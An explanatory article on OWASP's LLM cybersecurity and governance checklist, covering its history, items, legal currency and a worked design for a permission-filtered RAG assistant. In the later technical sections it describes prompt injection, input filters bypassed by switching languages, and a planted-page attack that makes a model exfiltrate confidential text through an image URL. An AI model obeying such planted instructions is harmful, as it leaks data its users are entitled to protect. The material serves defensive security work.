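# The OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist

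## What is the checklist, and how did it come about?

The LLM AI Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist is a free guide for organisations deciding whether and how to use large language models (LLMs), the AI that reads and writes text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is about 32 pages long and centres on 79 tick-box items in 13 areas, from threat modelling (a repeatable way of working out who could attack a system, how, and what would stop them) to regulation. OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) is intended for leaders in executive, technology, security, privacy, compliance and legal roles, and for the teams who defend an organisation's systems.

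The checklist's publisher, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), is a non-profit community that publishes free software-security guidance. It cannot make anyone follow the checklist and does not try to. In ITSPmagazine's podcast interview *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, lead author Sandy Dunn says OWASP is "not a standards body" and describes its members as working practitioners who write things that other practitioners can use.

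### The LLM Top 10 and its readers

The checklist grew out of another OWASP document, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks in software built on large language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*, Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, wrote the first draft alone over one weekend in spring 2023 because no comprehensive resource on LLM vulnerabilities existed. The OWASP Foundation approved the project in May. OWASP says it drew on nearly 500 experts to make the list, more than 125 of them active contributors.

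Version 1.0 of the LLM Top 10 came out on 1 August 2023. OWASP (2023) listed prompt injection first. In this attack, someone changes what a model does by giving it text that it treats as an instruction. The attacker can type the text in directly or plant it in an outside source, such as a web page, that the model will later read. The second item was insecure output handling, where an application accepts the model's output without checking it and so exposes backend systems.

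Both are problems for whoever builds the application, and OWASP describes the list's primary audience as the developers, data scientists and security experts who design LLM applications and plug-ins. An executive whose staff want to use a chatbot must first settle which tools they may use and with what data, who is accountable for the result, what the supplier's contract allows, and whether there is a business case at all. A list of software vulnerabilities is little help with these questions, and the checklist was OWASP's attempt to address them.

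The two audiences have since become less separate. The project behind the Top 10 became the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which OWASP promoted to flagship status in March 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Its 2026 edition of the Top 10 draws on thousands of real incidents, and OWASP now includes chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, among the list's readers (OWASP, 2026).

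### Why Dunn wrote it

Dunn was CISO at Quark IQ when the checklist came out, and had earlier been CISO at the health insurer Blue Cross of Idaho. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*, she began work on it in August 2023, after other CISOs and security practitioners she spoke with seemed confused about what to consider and where to start.

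In the podcast she says she kept meeting two extremes. Some organisations were committing fully to the technology, and she wanted to stop them before they connected a chatbot to their email and financial accounts. Others planned to block it, and her answer was "you're probably not blocking it", since there were already too many plug-ins and rival chatbots to keep out. She had joined the Top 10 project's online discussions to learn about the threats, and when she suggested a guide for people caught between the extremes, Wilson told her to set up a sub-project and get started. She told ITSPmagazine that she rewrote the text about five times, because the field was changing so fast and other members kept sending comments.

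Dunn wanted readers to come away with four messages, which she set out for Infosecurity Magazine:

- Generative AI differs so much from earlier technology that protecting an organisation takes a completely different mindset.
- Attackers have the advantage, because there is so much to attack and it is so complex. The first thing to address is how fast they can use AI to speed up their own work.
- Organisations should approach AI implementation holistically.
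- Existing law should inform the strategy. Few AI laws were enforceable at the time, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and American state privacy and security laws already affected what a business could do with AI.

Dunn's first draft covered law and regulation, mostly American, in more detail. When she began adding India, China and Spain, she concluded that the subject was bigger than LLMs. Her colleagues also found the draft too centred on the United States. Dunn and her colleagues kept the legal part general and left the detail to a sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange. Even so, 24 of the 79 items in the finished checklist are legal or regulatory, and the only jurisdictions named in the regulatory items are American states.

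### What the checklist takes for granted

The checklist sets out several pages of premises before its items. The most important is the technical point that an LLM's "control and data planes" cannot be strictly separated. Dunn explains this in the podcast by comparing an LLM with a database. A programmer who queries a database can write a fixed command with a slot for the user's input, and the database will treat anything in that slot as data, not as a command. An LLM has no such slot. The developer's rules, the user's question and any document the model fetches all arrive as text, and a sentence from any of them can work as an instruction. Dunn gives the example of a chatbot that New York City had set up to answer questions from the public. A man asked it about his small business and then for a poem about a wizard, and he got both. The poem did no harm beyond costing taxpayers money, but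 the same weakness lets an attacker ask for something worse. Developers can add rules to prevent this, but the rules make the tool less useful.

The next premise is that LLMs are nondeterministic, meaning the same prompt can produce different answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. One good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that later answers will also be good.

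After describing a new kind of system, Dunn and her team recommend old methods for securing it. They group prompt injection, badly designed plug-ins and remote code execution (an attacker running programs on someone else's machine) together, and claim that "existing best practices are the best way to solve these issues". This is reasonable for plug-ins and code execution, where ordinary design review and software testing apply, but at most half right for prompt injection. If nothing strictly separates instructions from data, established practice can limit what a fooled model is able to reach, but it cannot stop an attacker from fooling the model. Wilson makes much the same point in OWASP's 2026 announcement, where he recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail and placing enforceable controls around what it can access and do. Prompt injection was still the top risk on the 2026 list, as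 SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported. The claim about existing best practices is also hard to reconcile with Dunn's call for a completely different mindset, unless she means that the mindset must change while most of the controls stay.

The checklist also counts avoiding LLMs as a risk. It takes its definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. That definition covers a lost market as well as a stolen database, so the listed dangers of not adopting LLMs include competitive disadvantage, an outdated image, stagnating innovation and more human error. Dunn and her team offer no evidence for any of these. In the podcast she makes the narrower and stronger argument that attackers already use these tools, so a company that denies them to its own defenders leaves them badly outmatched.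 This is a good reason to let a security team use AI, but it has little bearing on whether the sales department should.

Shadow AI is the checklist's name for AI tools or features that people use in an organisation without its approval. Dunn (2024), in *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, argues that for many organisations it is the most pressing threat that involves no attacker. It enters by three routes: unapproved online tools, unsafe browser plug-ins, and LLM features that suppliers add in updates to software the organisation already uses. The third route is awkward because no employee has broken a rule and no approval process has run. The ranking is a practitioner's judgement, unsupported by figures, but it fits Dunn's view that a ban mostly fails to keep AI out.

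The checklist states that it is neither legal advice nor exhaustive, and that organisations are expected to go beyond it where their use or jurisdiction requires.

One of the technical claims is wrong, though. The introduction states that LLMs "employ semantic search rather than keyword search" and attributes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence, to this method. An LLM on its own generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, without searching anything, and a likely sentence can be false. The introduction is right that gaps and errors in the training data make this worse. Semantic search is a separate technique that finds documents by closeness of meaning. Developers often combine the two in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. The checklist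 describes LLMs and RAG more or less correctly in the sections about them. The error matters because managers who think of a chatbot as a search engine will assume that each answer came from a source they can look up.

### Five ways to deploy a model

How much of the checklist applies to an organisation depends on how it gets its model. Dunn and her team distinguish five deployment types, which they show in a diagram and describe as a trade-off between convenience and control. The types range from public consumer applications to proprietary models that an organisation trains on its private data. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, a newsletter walkthrough of the document, describes the same diagram as running from public API access and licensed models "all the way to custom models". An API lets a company's own software send requests to a model on someone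 else's computers.

With a public service, the supplier runs everything. The customer controls what its staff type in and which terms it accepts, but has little say over how the supplier trains or secures the model. With a licence, the customer can get better terms on matters such as data and availability. An organisation can also run a model trained by someone else on its own machines, or train it further on its own documents (fine-tuning). Each step gives the organisation more control and more to protect. A company that trains a custom model has to secure the training data, the training process and the finished model, which could be stolen. An organisation should choose according to how sensitive the use is, what capabilities it needs and what resources it has.

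The checklist doesn't label its items by deployment type. A firm that only pays for chatbot accounts will find an item on securing the training pipeline next to one on access control, and has to work out for itself that it should ask its supplier about the first.

### From 63 items to 79

Dunn dates her initial draft to 1 November 2023. The first public draft, version 0.5, followed on 6 December as *LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2023), with twelve listed contributors, including Wilson. A pre-release draft came on 15 February 2024 (the year is misprinted as 2023 in the revision history), and version 1.0 came four days later. By then, "Security" in the title had become "Cybersecurity". Most of the checklist's growth happened between versions 0.5 and 1.0.

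| Area | Items in version 0.5 | Items in versions 1.0 and 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial risk | 5 | 3 |
| Threat modelling | – | 7 |
| AI asset inventory | 6 | 6 |
| AI security and privacy training | 3 | 5 |
| Business cases | 6 | 6 |
| Governance | 6 | 6 |
| Legal | 13 | 14 |
| Regulatory | 10 | 10 |
| Using or implementing LLM solutions | 14 | 14 |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | – | 2 |
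| Model cards and risk cards | – | 3 |
| RAG | – | 2 |
| AI red teaming | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **63** | **79** |

All five new areas are technical. TEVV means checking a system throughout its life, model cards and risk cards are documents that describe a model and its possible harms, and red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would. The new areas contain less than their headings suggest. Two of the seven threat-modelling items rework entries that version 0.5 listed under adversarial risk, and both RAG items are only links to articles. The six business-case items, which were there from the start, are examples of possible uses, such as "enhanced innovation". The other 71 items in the checklist give the reader something to do or answer.

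The introduction changed as well. Version 0.5, the draft, has no passage on the risks of not adopting LLMs and doesn't use the term "shadow AI", although it already named online tools, browser plug-ins and third-party applications as immediate threats. The sentence about semantic search got slightly worse because version 1.0 dropped the draft's opening qualification, "It is not always a challenge".

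Version 1.1, which OWASP's page dates to 7 May 2024, is a light revision with no new items. Dunn and her team added a passage on Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI and the stronger requirements they expected from the country's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. They also credited the diagrams, several to Dunn, and made small changes of wording. They restored a remark from the draft, missing from 1.0, that generative AI often relies on LLMs.

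OWASP has published no numbered revision since. Its *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* page lists version 1.1 in English, a Japanese translation of 1.1, and a French translation of 1.0, which predates the passage on Canada. In late November 2026, OWASP was still offering the English text of May 2024.

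## What does it ask of managers and lawyers, and is the legal part still current?

Of the checklist's 79 items, 41 don't need an engineer. They cover business cases, governance, training, legal issues and regulation. The checklist gives no templates or model answers for these items, so readers have to decide what a finished item looks like and who should be responsible for it.

### Business cases and governance

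The checklist calls for a business case that weighs a proposed system's benefits against its risks and tests the return on investment. This requirement appears in the paragraph above the six business-case items, which are only sample uses. A page or two would be enough. Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to complaints. Writing a reply takes an employee 12 minutes, and checking a draft takes 3. If the employee has to rewrite one draft in four from scratch, the average reply takes 3 + ¼ × 12 = 6 minutes. The tool then saves half the time, not the three quarters that a demonstration with good drafts would have suggested. The business case would weigh that saving against the licence fee and the cost of wrong answers that employees miss. The head of complaints should be responsible for it, and the finance department should check the calculations.

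The governance area gives managers more to do. Its first item is a RACI chart, which shows for each task who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted beforehand and informed afterwards. For the insurer's tool it might begin like this:

| Task | Head of complaints | IT manager | CISO | Legal counsel | Complaints staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the tool | A | R | C | C | I |
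| Set rules on customer data | C | I | A | R | I |
| Check each draft reply | A | I | I | I | R |
| Deal with a data leak | I | R | A | C | I |

Every row of the RACI chart needs exactly one A, the person accountable for that task. The chart is most useful when people can't agree on a row, for instance because the CISO and the head of complaints each assumed the other would deal with a leak. Dunn wants named owners because someone who knows the system has to react quickly, before a fault damages established business processes.

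A risk register would satisfy the second item, which is to document AI risks and assign responsibility for them. It lists each risk with a named owner and a review date, and the CISO or chief risk officer would normally keep it. Two more items call for a data-management policy and a general AI policy. The data-management policy covers which classes of data may go into which tools, and limits a model to data that its least-privileged user may see. The general AI policy can mostly refer to the organisation's existing rules on data protection and software use. Legal and security staff would draft both policies for the executives to approve.

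Another item, on documenting "the sources and management" of data that the organisation uses from generative models, is unclear. The most sensible reading is that the organisation should keep a register of the reports, databases and code that contain model output, so that someone can find them if the model turns out to have been wrong.

The remaining governance item is an acceptable-use matrix, which tells employees what they may do with each tool. A small one could look like this:

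| Material | Public chatbot, private account | Assistant licensed by the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published marketing text | Allowed | Allowed |
| Internal memos | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Company source code | Prohibited | Allowed, with human review |
| Customers' personal data | Prohibited | Only with the privacy officer's approval |

An employee can check this in seconds, unlike most policies. It also addresses shadow AI the most directly of the 41 items, because it gives people an approved way to do most of what they would otherwise do in a private account. The CISO would probably be responsible for it, and would need to revise it whenever a supplier changes its terms.

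### Training

Three of the five training items are about courses. All users should learn about ethics, responsibility and legal matters such as warranties, licences and copyright. Security-awareness training should cover cloned voices and images and the expected growth in spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person). The teams that build and defend systems need training on how a model is deployed. Human resources could run the first course and the CISO the other two, with attendance records as evidence.

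Under the other two items, managers should discuss employees' concerns about planned LLM projects and "establish a culture" of open communication about how the organisation uses AI, including in managing its own staff. No document can prove that such a culture exists, but a published list of the organisation's AI uses, with the name of someone who answers questions, would be a reasonable minimum.

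In Europe some of this is now a legal duty. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required every provider of AI, and every deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work), to ensure that its staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", suited to what their staff know and do, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty also covers other people who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. A company that carries out the three course items properly has probably done most of what Article 4 now requires.

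### Contracts and ownership

The 14 legal items appear in no obvious order, but five of them concern contracts. A company that builds a service on someone else's model has agreements with both its supplier and its customers. The supplier's licence determines whether the supplier may keep and reuse prompts, who owns the output, and how far the supplier is liable. The company's own terms and warranties determine what it owes its customers. If the company promises accurate answers but its supplier doesn't, the company bears the loss when an answer is wrong. A lawyer can satisfy most of these items by comparing the two agreements and noting every mismatch. The company also needs agreements with its contractors, who may use AI on its work without mentioning it.

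One of the five items overstates what customer agreements can do. The checklist advises organisations to modify them "to prevent" liability for plagiarism, bias and intellectual property infringement. But terms of use bind only the people who accept them, so a photographer who never accepted them can still sue if the model has copied her picture.

Four items deal with ownership, and they mix two risks. The first is that the company may not own what the model writes. The checklist correctly warns American readers that copyright, which lets an owner stop others from copying a work, requires a human author. Code that a model wrote alone may therefore have no owner, and a competitor who obtains it lawfully could reuse it. The federal appeals court in Washington kept to this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, when it refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named his machine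 as the sole author. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) still calls it "The Human-Only Rule".

The case did not settle how much a person has to add to AI-generated work for copyright to protect it. A software firm's best protection is therefore a record of what its developers wrote, chose and changed. The head of engineering could keep this record, but no item in the checklist suggests it. The checklist also states the requirement for a human author as if it applied everywhere, although Britain's 1988 copyright act gave protection to computer-generated works with no human author.

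The other risk is that the output infringes someone else's rights. A model can reproduce protected text or code, and the company that publishes the result may be liable even if nobody there recognised it. Dunn and her team add that the output could be in jeopardy if the developer trained the model on "improperly obtained data". How the developer got its data mattered in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, a defence to copyright claims, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That case was about the developer's copying, and the writers who sued had not complained of infringing output. The ruling gives a customer good reason to ask for an indemnity, but it doesn't show that everything the model wrote for the customer infringes copyright.

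The simplest of the four items is to restrict or prohibit generative AI for products in which the company needs enforceable rights. Counsel and the product managers can decide which products those are and add them to the acceptable-use matrix.

### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses the other suffers. The checklist describes it as an attempt to place responsibility on whoever was more at fault or best able to prevent the harm. That is a fair principle to negotiate from, but the loss falls where the contract puts it, and a large supplier may agree to cover very little. Fault is also hard to establish, because an LLM's output depends on both the supplier's model and the customer's prompt. Dunn and her team recommend "guardrails" to determine which side caused an event. In practice this means keeping logs of prompts, outputs and model versions,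 and counsel should ask for this before signing.

The checklist also calls two common kinds of insurance "likely insufficient" for AI. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against executives over their decisions, while commercial general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. The checklist cites no policies or claims, but its judgement is plausible. A chatbot's bad advice usually costs a customer money without hurting anyone or breaking anything, and neither policy fits that well. AI that controls equipment could cause injury or property damage, which a separate checklist item addresses. The risk manager could put a few such scenarios to the company's broker and get the answers in writing.

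### Hiring and consent

In a legal item, the checklist warns that using AI in hiring and staff management could lead to claims of "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", two terms from American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact can occur without any intent to discriminate, when a neutral-looking test excludes one group much more than another and the employer cannot justify the test by the needs of the job.

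AI makes unintended discrimination easy to commit. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, below the four fifths that American agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough threshold for suspecting discrimination. This can happen without anyone telling the tool to prefer men. If it learned from past hiring decisions, it may have picked up that a gap in a CV predicts rejection, and more women than men have such gaps.

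Several regulatory items address this warning with questions that human resources should ask the supplier: how the developer trained and monitors the model, what corrections it has made for bias, what accommodation it offers applicants, and how it stores and deletes their data. A completed questionnaire would satisfy these items, but an employer would learn more by also running the comparison above on its own applicants.

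That test requires information about applicants' traits, and European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's Omnibus eased this restriction, so organisations that use AI may now exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic data) would not be enough, and if they delete the data afterwards. This permission matters to any European employer that acts on the checklist's bias items, but the checklist predates it.

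The last legal item is to ensure that AI systems don't collect or share sensitive information without "proper consent or authorization". The usual problem is that data given for one purpose is used for another. For example, a customer sends an insurer a medical letter to support a claim, and an employee pastes it into a chatbot, disclosing it to the chatbot's supplier. Consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a privacy officer should record which data goes to which AI supplier and on what ground.

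### The EU AI Act since 2024

Dunn and her team open the regulatory area with a short survey of the law, and this is the part that has aged worst. In version 1.0, Dunn predicts that the EU AI Act will apply "in 2025 at the earliest". That proved right for the first duties, but in late 2026 it is no help to a reader who needs to know which ones apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

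| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generators already on the market to mark their output |
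| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The 2027 date concerns employers most. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, and the Omnibus postponed their date from 2 August 2026. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Some employers may have longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

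Enforcement against the companies that make the models has begun. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. For providers of the most advanced models, though, it prefers to start with technical discussions, and the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the formal powers are for when those discussions are not enough.

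Enforcement can also reach these companies' customers. The Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and under the Omnibus it may investigate an organisation that uses such a system as well as its provider. It can inspect business premises and set daily penalties for obstruction.

The Act has also made one checklist item easier to complete. In 2024, a buyer who tried to "confirm the vendor's compliance with applicable AI laws" had little to ask for, but a procurement officer can now ask for three things. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the content they used for training, and give certain information to companies that build on their models.

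The legal and regulatory items don't cover disclosing AI use to the public. The EU now requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, employers themselves must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated publications on matters of public interest if no human has had editorial control. The training item about open communication comes closest to covering disclosure, but a company could complete every legal and regulatory item and still run an unlabelled chatbot.

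### Canada and the United States

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Dunn added to the checklist in version 1.1, never became law. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reports that the bill containing it died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eight months after version 1.1 came out.

The government introduced a new privacy bill on 15 June 2026. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows that the bill was at second reading that summer and had not yet been debated. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* finds no replacement for the AI act in it, but the bill would require organisations to explain automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The act that the checklist describes is therefore no longer the one Canadian readers need to prepare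 for.

One sentence on United States law was already out of date when version 1.0 of the checklist appeared in February 2024. It counts ten states with AI regulations, some still due to take effect before the end of 2023. The checklist also treats American AI regulation as part of consumer privacy law, which is now incomplete. Since 1 January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in employment decisions, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. The checklist's item on automated employment decisions names Vermont, California, Maryland, New York and New Jersey. Illinois appears only in the next item, on facial recognition and video analysis, so an employer who relied on the lists would miss the newer law.

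The checklist says that four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, are "closely monitoring hiring fairness", but federal policy has since moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Job applicants can still bring their own claims, so the advice to test hiring tools stands, but federal agencies are less likely to act than the checklist suggests.

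The checklist's section on red teaming lists the Biden administration among those that recommend the practice. Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, but Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Red teaming is still just as useful, but a security chief should not cite the order to a board as current policy.

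### How American is the final text?

Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine about cuts to the US-centred first draft. These were probably made before the first public draft, which already had all ten regulatory items. Seven of the ten name no law or place. They are instructions to find out which rules apply, review the AI tools used in hiring and question suppliers. These seven are still current despite the changes since 2024 because they leave the reader to look up the law, which requires someone with legal training.

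The other three items are specific to the United States. Two list states, and the third cites the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which gives those who run workplace pension plans duties that "a chatbot might not be able to meet". The regulatory items deal mainly with hiring and describe discrimination in American legal terms, while the GDPR appears only in the introductory survey. No item covers the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, or a person's right to challenge an automated decision. Lawyers at an EU company could use the seven general items as they stand, but would have to write the European ones themselves.

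## What does it ask of security and technical teams, and what does it miss?

The other 38 items, in eight areas, are for engineers and security staff. Most are one-line instructions or questions that give no method, so readers must already know how a control works to get much use from its item.

### How the main controls work

The three adversarial-risk items cover threats from outside the organisation. One is to study how competitors invest in AI, which is a job for the strategy department. Another is to re-examine controls that AI may have weakened. For example, a helpdesk can no longer rely on recognising a caller's voice before resetting a password, because attackers can clone voices. The third is to update the incident response plan.

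Two of the seven threat-modelling questions are about attackers who use AI against staff and customers. The checklist claims that AI-assisted spear phishing is now "exponentially more effective" but gives no figures. The other five questions are about the organisation's own AI. To answer them, a team maps the system's components, the data that flows between them and the trust boundaries, where data crosses between something the organisation controls and something it doesn't. At each boundary, the team works out what an attacker could send across and what the receiving side checks. An LLM application needs a boundary around every source of text the model reads, since any of them can contain an attacker's instructions.

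A team can only do this for systems it knows about, so the six inventory items should come first. They include a catalogue of AI tools and their owners, a list of data sources and their sensitivity, and a process for bringing in new tools. Another item is to add AI components to the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every component in a piece of software. When someone publishes a flaw in a component, the security team can search its SBOMs and find the affected systems in minutes. An SBOM can identify a model and its version, but it can't show whether the training data was clean.

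The checklist's 14 implementation items contain most of the controls. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Input checks look for attacks before the model reads the text, but attackers can often get around them by rephrasing or switching languages. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, describes an input filter that blocked English attempts to extract protected text but left leakage of 7.5% on Arabic queries and 17.5% on Swahili ones.

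Output checks are more dependable because they treat whatever the model writes as untrusted. If the answer will appear on a web page, the application removes scripts and links to unknown sites. If it will become a database command, the application accepts only a few permitted forms. Ordinary code can apply these rules however the attacker manipulated the model.

The checklist recommends requesting audits, code reviews and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) of suppliers, and asking about their resilience and service levels. A small customer can't send auditors into a large AI company, so it will usually have to accept an independent auditor's report. Service levels are easier to assess. A promise of 99.9% availability still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and the customer should decide what its staff will do in those hours.

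Other items prepare teams for when a control fails. One is to map the system's logging and confirm that the records are secure. A useful log records who asked, which documents the system retrieved, which model version answered, and the answer itself. Because it contains copies of sensitive text, it needs protection from casual readers as well as from tampering. Another item is to add an LLM incident to tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency.

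The checklist gives little detail on the remaining areas. The two TEVV items are to test throughout the model's life and to report regularly to executives. Continuous testing matters because a supplier can change a model while the customer's code stays the same. Three items cover reviewing and keeping model cards and risk cards. The developer usually writes these cards, so they are more useful for finding a model's stated limits than for showing that it is secure. The one item on red teaming is to make it standard practice.

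Much of the missing method is in the resource tables at the back, which list 12 resources from OWASP and ten from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. A team that has identified a threat can look up the technique there, then try it on its own system with Arsenal, a plug-in for MITRE's testing platform. For SBOMs the tables recommend CycloneDX, a standard format, and for web applications the Application Security Verification Standard, a list of requirements that testers can check. But no checklist item refers to a particular entry in these resources, so readers have to match items to entries themselves. That could take a while, because OWASP's *AI Exchange*, one of the listed resources, now has 384 pages, about 12 times as many as the checklist.

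### A RAG assistant over 10,000 documents

Suppose a company builds a RAG assistant over 10,000 documents, of which 2,000 are public, 7,000 internal and 1,000 confidential. Customers may see only the public documents. Employees may also see the internal ones, and a few directors may see everything.

The relevant guidance is the checklist's governance rule that a model may use only data cleared for the "minimum access level of any user". Customers have the lowest access level here and are cleared for only 2,000 of the company's 10,000 documents, so the company has to build the assistant on those and leave out the other 8,000. The two articles linked in the checklist's RAG area don't help, since neither title mentions security.

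This is very safe, because a faulty filter or clever prompt can't expose a document that the system doesn't hold. But employees can't ask the assistant about the expenses policy, and some will paste the policy into a private chatbot instead, which is the shadow AI that Dunn worries about.

The alternative is to index all 10,000 documents and filter every search by the user's permissions. The system stores an access label with each passage, checks who is asking, and gives the model only the passages that person may see. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends this kind of permission-aware storage, with strict partitions between groups of users. The filter has to run before the model reads anything, because the model can't reveal a passage it never received, but an attacker may get it to ignore an instruction to keep one secret.

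Ordinary code should also make the access decision. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter that uses a language model to enforce access rules. The filter was right 85% of the time on test data, and a 15% error rate is far too high for confidential documents.

A third design gives each group of users its own index. The three compare like this, counting one index entry per document:

| | Minimum-access rule | One index, filtered by user | One index per group |
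| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents open to customers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Documents open to employees | 2,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Documents open to directors | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Index entries | 2,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 |

Filtering makes searches less efficient. If the system picks the five closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, a customer will be left with one on average, assuming public documents are as likely to match as any others. The search therefore has to consider more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how many times more by dividing the number of entries in the index by the number the user may see, and rounding up. The factor is 5 for customers (10,000 ÷ 2,000) and 2 for employees.

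Separate indexes avoid the wider search but store shared documents more than once, so the last column has 2,000 + 9,000 + 10,000 = 21,000 entries. Han and colleagues' method compromises by copying some groups of documents and merging others within a storage limit. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. With only 10,000 documents, the extra computation and storage would be small.

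The designs differ more in what can go wrong. All three depend on correct labels. If someone marks 1% of the confidential documents as public, ten of them become available to customers whichever design the company chose. Filtering also depends on identifying the user correctly and updating permissions when people change jobs.

Filtering also fails to stop an attack that the minimum-access rule prevents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document. Suppose a director asks a question, and the search returns a confidential report and a public page that an attacker has altered. The director is allowed to see both, so a correctly working filter passes both to the model. But the altered page could instruct the model to add an image whose web address contains text from the report. When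 the director's browser loads the image, the attacker's server receives the text. An output check that removes outside links would stop this.

The minimum-access rule makes the most sense for a model that the company trains on its own documents. Training blends the documents into the model, and no filter can then reliably withhold a particular document from a particular user. In RAG the documents stay outside the model, so leaving out 8,000 of them is harder to justify. The company could reasonably put the 1,000 confidential documents in a separate system for directors and filter the other 9,000. If it also gave customers their own system, it would satisfy the rule without leaving out any documents.

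### Taking the assistant through the other areas

The threat model for the filtered version should cover a customer who asks for internal documents, an outsider who plants text, and a director who copies confidential files in bulk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a weakness that no retrieval filter can fix. If a developer puts a password in the assistant's standing instructions, the model may reveal it to anyone. Keeping secrets out of those instructions prevents this.

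In the inventory, the company lists the assistant and its owner, the model and its version, the three classes of documents, and the database that holds the index. This database stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It needs the same sensitivity rating as the documents, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from vectors. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, text reconstructed from unencrypted vectors scored 83 out of 100 for word overlap with the original, and encryption cut the score to 12.

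A tester can check the filter simply by logging in as a customer and searching for known internal and confidential documents. The filter fails if even one passage from them reaches the model. Leaks in the answers are harder to test for. When Liu and colleagues added a guard against word-for-word copying to a test system, long copied passages disappeared completely, but an attacker who adapted its questions over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Testers should therefore look for leaked facts as well as copied sentences. They should also measure whether the assistant is still useful, since one defence in the survey cut an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

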